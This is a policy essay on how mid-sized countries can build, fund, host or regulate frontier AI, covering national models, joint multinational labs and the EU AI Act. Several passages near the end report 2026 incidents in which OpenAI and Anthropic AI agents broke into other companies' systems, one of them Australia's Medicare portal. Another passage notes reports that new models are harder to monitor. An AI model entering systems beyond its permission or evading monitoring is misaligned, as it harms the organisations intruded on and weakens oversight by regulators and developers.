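Switzerland's Apertus model is an entirely public project. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer, and published the training methods as well as the weights. Apertus was never a frontier model, and its larger version has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4. Switzerland gained a multilingual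 model whose training outsiders can inspect, and a group of public researchers with experience training such a model.

South Korea wants its models to compete with the best. According to Chatham House, it announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of a system depends on a foreign company or government. That August the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build models with 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. It offered the teams chips and data and planned to eliminate the weakest at regular reviews.

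The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Naver's model used a component from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent enough. Strict sovereignty rules can therefore exclude some of a country's most experienced developers, as they did with Naver. The teams are private companies, so the state steers the models through its selection criteria and its chips rather than through ownership.

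### What $20 billion a year would buy

A country with a GDP of $2 trillion, a little less than Canada's, would spend $20 billion a year on AI if it committed 1% of GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. The country's budget would be less than 3% of that, though some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

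A budget of $20 billion a year is very large by the standards of public spending. The European Union plans to invest €20 billion in total in its network of "AI Factories". Canada's stake in Cohere is about a seventeenth of one year's budget in this example. South Korea comes closest. Its $75 billion, spread evenly over five years, would be $15 billion a year, from an economy of slightly under $2 trillion.

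The Schwarz campus implies a rough hardware price of $127,000 to $150,000 per chip at September's exchange rate, assuming that the total includes the chips as well as the buildings. At that price, $20 billion would buy between 130,000 and 160,000 chips, with nothing left for electricity or salaries. If each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, which is roughly right for Nvidia's recent designs, the country would have about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

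Training a single model is much more affordable. The budget would cover forty training runs at $500 million each, which is within the OECD-site essay's range for 2025, or five at $4 billion each, in line with the projections it cites for later years. These figures leave out much of a developer's spending, including failed experiments and the cost of serving users. Still, 3,800 chips like those behind Mistral Large 4 would cost only about half a billion dollars at the Schwarz price, so money alone doesn't prevent a country of this size from training a model just behind the best Chinese ones.

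The country could also buy shares in existing developers. Mistral's September valuation was about $24 billion, less than fifteen months of the budget. One year's budget of $20 billion would buy about 2% of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation given in ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. Matching the leading American developers would take several times that budget. Leicht's estimate for a joint project among democracies works out at $125 billion a year.

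### Jobs, researchers and knowledge

In return for Canada's money, Cohere promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in the country by 2030. That is C$1.6 million of public capital per job, which would be a very high price for jobs alone, but the government also gets shares that could rise in value or become worthless. The promised infrastructure is worth only slightly more than the stake, and some of it might have been built in Canada anyway.

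Data centres create most of their jobs during construction. Once a site is running, local staff handle power, cooling and faulty hardware, while the developer's engineers can prepare and supervise training from another continent. Tax revenue depends on the deal, since governments often offer tax exemptions to attract these projects. There is little evidence that a country learns how to build frontier models from hosting data centres alone.

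Companies seem to learn more when they run their own computing hardware. Schwarz began as a retailer and now has a cloud division, Stackit, which will supply Cohere with computing power. Mistral still rents some of its capacity, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that it eventually intends to use only capacity it builds. Both companies need to hire people who can run large clusters, and those people can later move to other local employers. A government that wants this benefit from a foreign data centre could ask for a domestic operator, or for a share of the machines for its own researchers.

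A foreign laboratory draws more directly on a country's researchers, and may take some of them away. Chatham House says Google's purchase of DeepMind started a steady flow of AI specialists to the United States and, within Britain, from universities into industry. It attributes much of this to pay but gives no count, and some of these people would have left for American salaries without the sale. Migration figures can miss the move into industry, because a professor who joins DeepMind stops training students but stays in London.

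Other researchers leave foreign companies to start domestic ones. Mensch worked at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral, and his co-founders, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, came from Meta. All three had worked in those companies' Paris offices, so France has its leading developer partly because American companies ran laboratories there. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was a Google intern when he co-wrote the paper behind today's large language models, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). These are success stories, and the colleagues who moved to California and stayed get little coverage.

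Mid-sized countries may be gaining ground in the competition for AI researchers. Stanford HAI found that far fewer researchers now move to the United States than in 2017, though its figures don't show where they go instead. Chatham House says layoffs and tighter visa rules are endangering America's supply of foreign talent. China is competing for the same people, and some of its cities offer them free housing.

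A government can also learn from a developer it hosts. Before publishing the weights of Large 4, Mistral planned to give public authorities and selected security companies a version with lighter safeguards and stronger cyber capabilities. Officials could then study those capabilities before criminals had access to them. Cohere agreed to continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute as part of its investment deal, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. No general law requires developers to make such arrangements, so another developer in the same country could refuse.

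### Which government can give orders

Hosting a laboratory would be most valuable if it let the government decide how the laboratory develops AI. Under international law, a state may pass laws about conduct abroad if it has a real connection with that conduct, but it needs another state's consent to send inspectors or police there. In practice, a state's authority over a developer therefore depends on what the developer has in its territory.

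| What is in the country | What the government can do | What it cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Question them, demand documents they hold, set visa and employment rules | Decisions and files of colleagues abroad |
| Servers | Inspect them, seize them, cut their power, attach conditions to permits | Copies of the model elsewhere |
| Headquarters and incorporation | Order the whole company to act, block its sale | Foreign assets, if another state objects |
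| Parent company | Order the parent to instruct its subsidiaries, wherever they are | Acts that a subsidiary's host country forbids |

All four can be in different countries, so more than one government can have a claim. Britain has DeepMind's headquarters and many of its staff, and Parliament could require the laboratory to test its models or report accidents. Alphabet could respond by moving a project to California, and Britain couldn't order it back. When Google bought DeepMind, British ministers also didn't have the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force in January 2022 and lets them block takeovers in AI.

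The United States has legal power over DeepMind through its parent, Alphabet. The CLOUD Act covers data that Alphabet stores in London, and American export controls still apply to technology after it leaves the country. The order of June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar order to Google could prevent DeepMind's researchers in London from using a model they had helped to build. If British law required what American law prohibited, Alphabet would have to break one of them, and it has far more to lose in the United States. The European Union has had a similar problem since 1996, when it forbade its companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Many have complied anyway to protect their American business.

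France has a stronger claim over Mistral, which has its headquarters there and trains in Europe. The company also runs a European service itself, under European law and without other digital suppliers. But Mistral's chips come from Nvidia, so Washington could restrict its future purchases. French authority over a model also weakens once its weights are public. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. A French court could have stopped the release, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad.

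Canada has tried to gain authority by buying shares in Cohere. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the investment gives Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. At Cohere's target valuation, C$1.6 billion buys about 4.5%, less than half the percentage stake ASML took in Mistral in 2025. A shareholder of that size can't outvote the others, so "control" is an exaggeration unless the contract includes special rights.

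The conditions on the money probably matter more than the votes. Cohere has to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, which keeps the whole company within reach of Canadian law. The government will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones, although Solomon declined to disclose the terms, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. The government can withhold the next payment if Cohere breaks a promise, but after the last payment it will need other means, such as the courts or new legislation.

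Hosting developers gives a government the opportunity to regulate them, but they have no new duties until it does so. DeepMind has been based in Britain for more than a decade, yet Schwab and colleagues found no legal duty there to evaluate models. A data centre gives the host even less leverage. The Emirates could cut the power to a training run in Abu Dhabi, but the developer could resume it in Texas from a saved copy.

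### The case for safety research

A centre for safety research studies how models fail and how to prevent those failures, without needing to train a frontier model. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025, started with about $30 million in donations, roughly 0.15% of the $20 billion budget. Some centres, including Canada's institute and the larger British AI Security Institute, belong to governments, and others are universities or charities.

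Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. If each of Large 4's trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model needs about a terabyte of memory. A single server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips can hold it, whereas Mistral needed 3,800 chips for training. At the Schwarz price, the eight chips would cost a little over $1 million. Researchers with one such server could examine the model's internal workings, try to defeat its safeguards, or test whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. They would need more machines to run thousands of tests at once, but still only a small fraction of what a developer needs.

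Safety research also trains the kind of experts a government needs when it buys AI or drafts laws about it. Chatham House similarly argues that working on selected parts of frontier AI lets countries anticipate disruption without paying to join the race.

But such a centre brings in little money. Once its researchers publish a better test, every country can use it, including those that paid nothing. Chatham House warns that too much emphasis on research can hinder the adoption of AI, and a government that mainly wants growth may do better to spend on adoption. Private developers want the same specialists and can pay them more, so a successful centre may end up training staff for American companies.

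Access is the more serious difficulty. Open-weight models let outsiders study almost everything about a finished system, but the strongest American models are closed, and new dangers are likely to appear in them first. A safeguard that works on Large 4 may fail on a more capable model. Studying how dangerous behaviour arises during training can also require repeated training runs, which brings back part of the cost. A safety centre in a mid-sized country can do much useful work with open-weight models, but to study the most advanced models it needs the developers' cooperation and, after June 2026, perhaps the US government's permission.

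## Could several countries build a frontier model together?

A country with an economy the size of Canada's could pay for a training run, but not for the computing power that OpenAI or Google adds each year. Several countries together might be able to pay for that much. They can split the fixed cost of training, and each then pays only for its own inference.

Four proposals build on this idea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of governments could train a frontier model within a few years. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint company modelled on the European aircraft maker. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" propose a public laboratory like the particle-physics centre near Geneva. *Capability club*, published in February 2026 by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think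 tank, describes a looser group that would share research and machines.

| | Blueprint | Airbus for AI | CERN for AI | Capability club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Not fixed | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and others | Any interested states | EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea |
| Funding | Money or contributions in kind | National AI budgets, state shareholdings, advance orders | Contributions by national income, if it copied CERN | Public and private money, with fees for using EU sites |
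| Compute | European and other members' sites, existing and planned | Members' public computers | A shared facility | EU sites, in exchange for access to partners' machines |
| Governance | Appointed managers under state oversight | A company whose leaders make the commercial decisions | A council of member states, if it copied CERN | Undecided |
| Who may use the model | Founders decide, probably through licences | National members adapt and run it | Everyone, if it published its work as CERN does | Members, with exports to poorer countries |
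| Safety | Responsible development, without set tests | Independent audits, in one optional version | Depends on the founders | Left for later |

In the Airbus version, each country would nominate a company or public laboratory, such as Mistral, Cohere or Japan's RIKEN institute. Together they would train base models and sell access through a single service. National members would then adapt the models to local languages and run them, much as national airlines buy and fly Airbus planes. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with a three-month, ten-person pilot using 100,000 chip-hours, worth about $150,000. Mistral's cluster of 3,800 chips could supply that in just over a day. The pilot could show whether the laboratories work well together, but it would be too small to show whether they could reach the frontier.

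ECFR wants the members of its proposed coalition to bet on research that the leading developers may be neglecting, such as AI for robots, hoping to find a cheaper route to the frontier. It would leave regulation until later because Japan, India and most other candidates care more about innovation. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead considers a public-private partnership of allies led by the United States. That would make American chips easier to get, but the allies would still depend on decisions in Washington.

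### Checking the Blueprint's numbers

Abecassis and colleagues begin with the computing power mid-sized countries already have. In October 2025, the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States were equal to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These counts miss a great deal. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI alone could use 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The figure for the other six G7 countries is probably too low as well, but a better count is unlikely to close their gap of almost fourteen to one with the United States.

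The plan therefore depends on data centres that nobody has built yet. Abecassis and colleagues counted on having five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. The European Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings says the first sites will probably start operating in mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. At the Schwarz campus's price per chip in Germany, €30 billion would buy 230,000 to 270,000 chips, about half the number in the Blueprint.

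Even the full 500,000 chips might not be enough. If each matched two and a half H100s, they would add up to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity then grew only as fast as world chip sales, by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach about 17 million by mid-2028. Newer chips would narrow the gap somewhat, but the gigafactories will also have other customers.

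Chips in five countries are also less useful for training than the same number in one place. Developers can spread a training run across several sites. In *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, Abecassis and colleagues point to a project on federated learning between France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so sensitive data stays on site. But Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage, and they want only a few core sites.

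Their cost estimates assume that costs keep growing at past rates. The most expensive training run would go from $480 million in 2025 to $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the hardware for a leading cluster would go from $3 billion to $5.7 billion and then $20.6 billion. The 2026 cluster figure already looks low. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, or $15 billion a year. That rent includes xAI's running costs and profit, so it is only roughly comparable to the hardware estimate. Total spending has also risen quickly. The Blueprint put American companies' AI investment at more than $300 billion for 2025, and the largest of them planned more than twice that in capital spending for 2026.

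A group of countries could still afford one training run at these prices. Staying at the frontier is harder because it takes repeated runs and many failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues say their partnership would probably need much more investment to keep up, and they give no date for a competitive model beyond "the next few years".

Their evidence on talent is a count of 87 highly cited researchers with ties to countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left those countries long ago. It also relies on citations, which measure the influence of papers, some of them old, and don't show who can train a large model today. Leicht thinks a joint project would mainly need people who now work for frontier developers, because they would bring those companies' unpublished methods with them. He expects hiring to become a harder way to get these methods as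 developers limit what each employee knows.

Data is a smaller obstacle. Most training text is public. Paying experts to label and correct examples is the expensive part, but partners could share that cost. They could also offer data from their own industries.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. He invites readers to treat it either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work. He is confident only that his budget figures are of the right order of magnitude.

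| Item | Cost over four years (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for programming | 3 |

If each chip is worth two and a half H100s, the chips would provide more than four times the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The staff budget includes guaranteed pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for about seven founders. Leicht thinks they would need that much to give up their shares in American companies. If all went well, the project would have a first model soon after its first clusters started up, and that model would be a few months behind the frontier. The project might release a frontier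 model about two years after the project's launch.

Private investors outside the United States could not supply this much money, so Leicht expects national treasuries to pay most of it. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* also describes Europe as structurally disadvantaged in raising money on the scale frontier AI needs. An average of $125 billion a year is less than 1% of the EU's GDP, so the problem is more political than economic. Brookings suggests that the EU issue a joint bond. But changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member's consent, and opponents would probably challenge the borrowing in court.

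The partners would then argue over what each gets for its money. According to Brookings, EU governments already compete over which country will host computing sites, whose national company will lead and who will get the jobs. Leicht proposes spreading the project across several cities, which should help win political support but could leave its researchers too scattered. Tan and colleagues would rule out permanent national quotas and begin with four laboratories rather than twenty. Brookings would require a supermajority for large spending decisions, so that no single member could block them.

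A partner might also leave. Washington could offer one government data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for abandoning the others. For this reason, Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members, and would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He wants members to hand over most of their contribution, in money and other resources, at the outset, on terms that would prevent them from taking it back if they left.

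### American chips and American pressure

All these plans depend on Nvidia continuing to sell chips to the partners. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means chips from American companies. A US administration that has restricted foreign access to models might not let allies buy the hardware to build a rival model.

Leicht proposes a counter-threat. If Washington blocked the chips, the partners would withhold lithography machines and materials that American developers and Nvidia need. The Dutch experience suggests that such threats are weak, since ASML relies on American parts. Leicht thinks his version has a better chance because many countries would make the threat together and ask only for normal sales to continue. Nvidia would also have a commercial reason to argue the partners' case in Washington. But the partners would use up their best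 bargaining assets on this one project.

Many likely partners are moving closer to the United States. On 15 November 2026, Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were among nine countries that signed a declaration on AI supply chains with it, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Those five are all of ECFR's proposed non-EU members except Canada, and Australia is also one of Leicht's core members. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign a week later.

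The declaration came out of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Signing it doesn't prevent countries from building a model together, but the US government may take a different view. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The letter ruled out joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project among allies.

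### Is second place worth having?

The proposals differ most over what happens if the project falls short. Abecassis and colleagues say it would still bring researchers home, build useful infrastructure and strengthen members in negotiations. Leicht sees little point in a developer that stays a few months behind. If the United States restricts its best models, Leicht argues, such a developer will not be good enough and will struggle to copy systems it can't see. If the models remain available, countries would do better to buy them.

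A joint model that trailed the frontier could still help during a short interruption in access to the leading models, but governments can already download Chinese models that would serve much the same purpose at almost no cost. A joint model's independence from both China and the United States would therefore have to justify most of its cost.

Leicht is more hesitant in his essay than in Reed's summary of his view. He expects governments to refuse, and for now he still prefers deals for access to American models.

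A joint laboratory would also add a competitor to a race that already worries safety researchers. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to improve the race because it would not need short-term profit, and its responsible approach might force other developers to raise their standards to keep their staff. But they also promise members stronger armed forces, which would give the United States and China a reason to move faster. Hiring people for what they know about rivals' methods would also spread those methods to another developer.

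Governments that had spent hundreds of billions would also find it hard to stop the project if the model behaved dangerously. Before training began, they could reduce that risk by agreeing on which tests the model must pass and who could halt the work. Neither the Blueprint nor *Airbus for AI* sets such terms.

### What Airbus and CERN had

France and Germany founded Airbus because none of Europe's aircraft makers was large enough to compete with Boeing on its own, and Spain and Britain joined later. Governments paid for early development and promised orders. Brookings adds that Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet and responsibility for delivering aircraft. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and spent years on standards and pilots without producing a rival to the American cloud companies.

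As in the aircraft industry of the 1960s, a few American companies dominate AI, new entrants face enormous costs, and governments treat the technology as strategic. But Leicht's project would cost at least 25 times as much as Boeing's 747 programme, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money, according to Tan and colleagues.

Airbus also had few customers, many of them national airlines that governments could influence. AI developers have to win over millions of people and companies. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in mid-2025, according to Tan and colleagues. Governments could buy a joint model for their own offices, but many private companies would use it only if governments protected it from competition.

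The work on an aircraft was also easier to divide than the work on a frontier model. Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail, while France handled avionics and final assembly. Partners in AI can share data preparation, testing and local adaptation, but the largest training runs still work best in one place.

Airbus also had decades to catch up. It began in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. AI developers release new models every few months, so a partnership that took even five years to agree on its sites and each country's share would probably start too far behind. Relying on American suppliers was less of a problem for Airbus. Its first airliner, the A300, used engines from General Electric, which profited from the sales, as Nvidia would from a joint AI project.

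CERN succeeded under different conditions. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members together pay a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, divided according to national income. They share one main site, and because they publish their results, they have few profits to fight over. CERN also had no companies building rival accelerators or offering its physicists millions to leave.

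Only the high shared cost clearly carries over from CERN to frontier AI. Private developers compete for the same researchers and protect their methods as trade secrets. A joint laboratory that published everything would help its competitors and might release dangerous capabilities, but if it kept its work secret, it would have to decide which members could see it and who could sell it. Tan and colleagues therefore doubt that a CERN for AI could produce a competitive product, though they think it would create public value and protect sovereignty.

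A CERN-like laboratory would make more sense for safety research, because its members would want others to use the results, but it would not give them a frontier model of their own.

### A narrower joint project

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea focus on AI for critical and regulated sectors, such as hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence. Buyers there care about who operates a system and which country's law applies, so a trusted supplier can win contracts without having the cheapest or most capable model. The partners would share large training runs, computing power and some data, while companies in each country built the final products. They would use American or Chinese open-weight models where these were safe and cheap to adapt.

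They could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines. Its first major model is due around fiscal year 2028. The project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American hardware. Competition will also be strong in this field. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which is why Brookings advises against competing on price.

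Public purchasing could provide much of the money. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year. If they reserved 1% of that for joint AI systems, the project would have €20 billion in annual orders, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers could compete for public contracts in one another's markets. World trade rules limit discrimination against other foreign suppliers but allow some security exceptions.

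This plan is also expensive. Brookings estimates it would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the tens of billions that governments now seem likely to provide. Unlike Leicht's project, it can start small and produce something useful at each stage. A reliable control system for a railway keeps its value even if OpenAI releases a much better chatbot. But the partners would still have to import frontier models for cyber defence, and they would gain little influence over how American and Chinese developers train them.

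### What governments have paid for so far

No government appears to have committed money to a joint frontier model by November 2026. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha comes closest to a cross-border developer. Canada and Germany both support it, and Germany plans to be a major customer, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. But the roughly $600 million that came with the original deal is private money from Schwarz Group, and Canada's stake in Cohere is a national investment in one company.

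France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, backed by 30 leading researchers. ECFR describes it as an effort to attract public and private funds for research breakthroughs, which falls well short of funding a shared frontier model. The EU has also funded joint language models through research groups such as OpenEuroLLM, but Tan and colleagues do not consider them competitive with those of the leading developers. The gigafactory tender is much larger, but it funds computing sites and does not settle who will train which models on them.

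In October 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Existing partnerships are far smaller. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* reports an April 2026 speech in which Britain's technology secretary described a science partnership with Germany whose joint project, on quantum technology, was worth £6 million.

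## What rules have mid-sized countries made, and whom do they bind?

A government can pass a law without a foreign partner, and writing one costs far less than training a model. Most mid-sized countries have published rules or guidance on general-purpose AI in the past few years. Little of it is binding, and very little applies to the companies that train the models. The most detailed evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who catalogued the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026.

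### Duties on developers and duties on deployers

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, write code that exploits it and lock the patient records. One company trained the model, and a second built it into a coding assistant that the criminal subscribed to. The hospital also uses AI tools, but they played no part in the attack.

A law that binds deployers could require the hospital to test its own AI tools and have staff check the tools' results. Those checks would not have stopped the attack, because the hospital never deployed the model that the criminal used. The law could also require the seller of the coding assistant to watch for suspicious customers. The seller might then have detected the criminal, who could have switched to another product built on the same model.

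A duty on the developer would apply earlier and would require it to test before release whether the model can break into computer systems, and to strengthen the safeguards if it can. Every product built on the model would benefit. The duty matters most for open-weight models, because no supplier is monitoring a criminal who runs a downloaded copy. Deployer duties are still useful for other problems. If an AI tool misreads scans from one hospital's machines, the hospital is more likely to notice than a developer in California.

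Many rules don't make clear which company they apply to. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a subtype of it, such as generative AI. Half describe a model, which suggests that the rule applies to the developer. Only four clearly describe a system built on a model, which could mean that the rule applies to a deployer. Most of the others don't make clear whether they cover models or systems. The European Union is the only jurisdiction in the sample that separates models from systems in binding law. It uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

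### How the survey worked

Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read, so the results don't represent mid-sized countries in general. They looked for four kinds of provision:

- Systemic risk assessment covers duties to look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a serious accident.
- Evaluation and verification covers duties to measure what a model does or to check claims about it.
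- Prohibitions and monitoring covers bans on particular uses, capabilities or results, and arrangements for detecting breaches.
- Serious incident reporting covers duties to notify someone after a death, a serious injury, major disruption to infrastructure or similar harm.

A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype, or dealt with risks specific to it. The team found 101 such documents, which contained 382 relevant provisions.

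Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where they found no rule. They entered one only after searching every type of official source for that jurisdiction and showing the results to an outside expert. Most legal trackers leave a blank where they have no entry, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked. South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, has no rules in any of the four areas. A more thorough search could still overturn some of these findings.

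The study is a working paper and is still open to corrections. A language model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text, although a researcher checked every record against the original source. Nobody on the team read Korean, German, Hebrew or Arabic well. The study leaves out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so completely. The study records what the documents require but doesn't show whether anyone complies.

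### Many provisions, few binding duties

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas according to the paper's summary, but fifteen according to its conclusion. The difference may come from Taiwan, which has rules on evaluation in the results table but none in the text. Only the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area.

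The table shows that the number of provisions is a poor guide to their legal force. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding national provisions, though EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding provisions | Provisions on incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
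| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | 3 |

All twelve British provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The two Emirati provisions apply only in a financial free zone in Dubai.

Of the provisions on risk assessment, 46% assign it to a public authority rather than a company. Fewer than a quarter require whoever does the assessment to send it to a named authority, so a company could find a serious danger and not report it. Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties in force that apply to developers across the whole economy.

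There are 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 let organisations assess themselves and six are in binding law. Most of the 136 name a type of test without saying what result counts as a pass. According to the paper's summary, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the paper's evaluation chapter also counts Article 30 of South Korea's law. The EU is therefore the only clear case, and South Korea is a possible second.

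Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 cover a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. A regulator can test for a banned capability before a model is released, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. One provision prohibits a capability or use related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None prohibits the ability to carry out cyberattacks, though the criminal in the hospital example would be breaking ordinary criminal law.

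Incident reporting is the weakest area. Only three provisions combine a deadline with a consequence for missing it, two in EU law and one that applies to Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer is legally required to report a serious incident, so Australia had no such rule when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal in June 2026.

Non-binding guidance can still have force when it comes from a regulator with other powers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignores this guidance risks losing its licence. But a financial regulator has authority only over the firms it supervises, and its existing reporting rules may cover fraud or data loss without covering model failures.

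Some governments may prefer to regulate deployers. Leicht argues that mid-sized countries should concentrate on how organisations use AI, and Schwab and colleagues observe that most of their sample already does. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Brazil's bill dates from 2023, and two Chilean experts expected Chile's to stall in its present form.

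### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

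The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In the hospital example, the model's developer would have had to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act doesn't require an outside organisation to do this testing.

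A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does so in another way.

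Signing the code gives a company limited legal protection. Providers may use the code as evidence of compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. Amendments in 2026 removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

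The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

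Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other companies' systems. One likely difficulty is that Anthropic's models broke in during the company's own tests, not while a customer was using them. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office is now investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

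In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, campaigners were still urging it to move from questions to evaluations and, where necessary, fines. The EU has shown that it can make developers answer questions, but it has not yet shown that it will penalise them.

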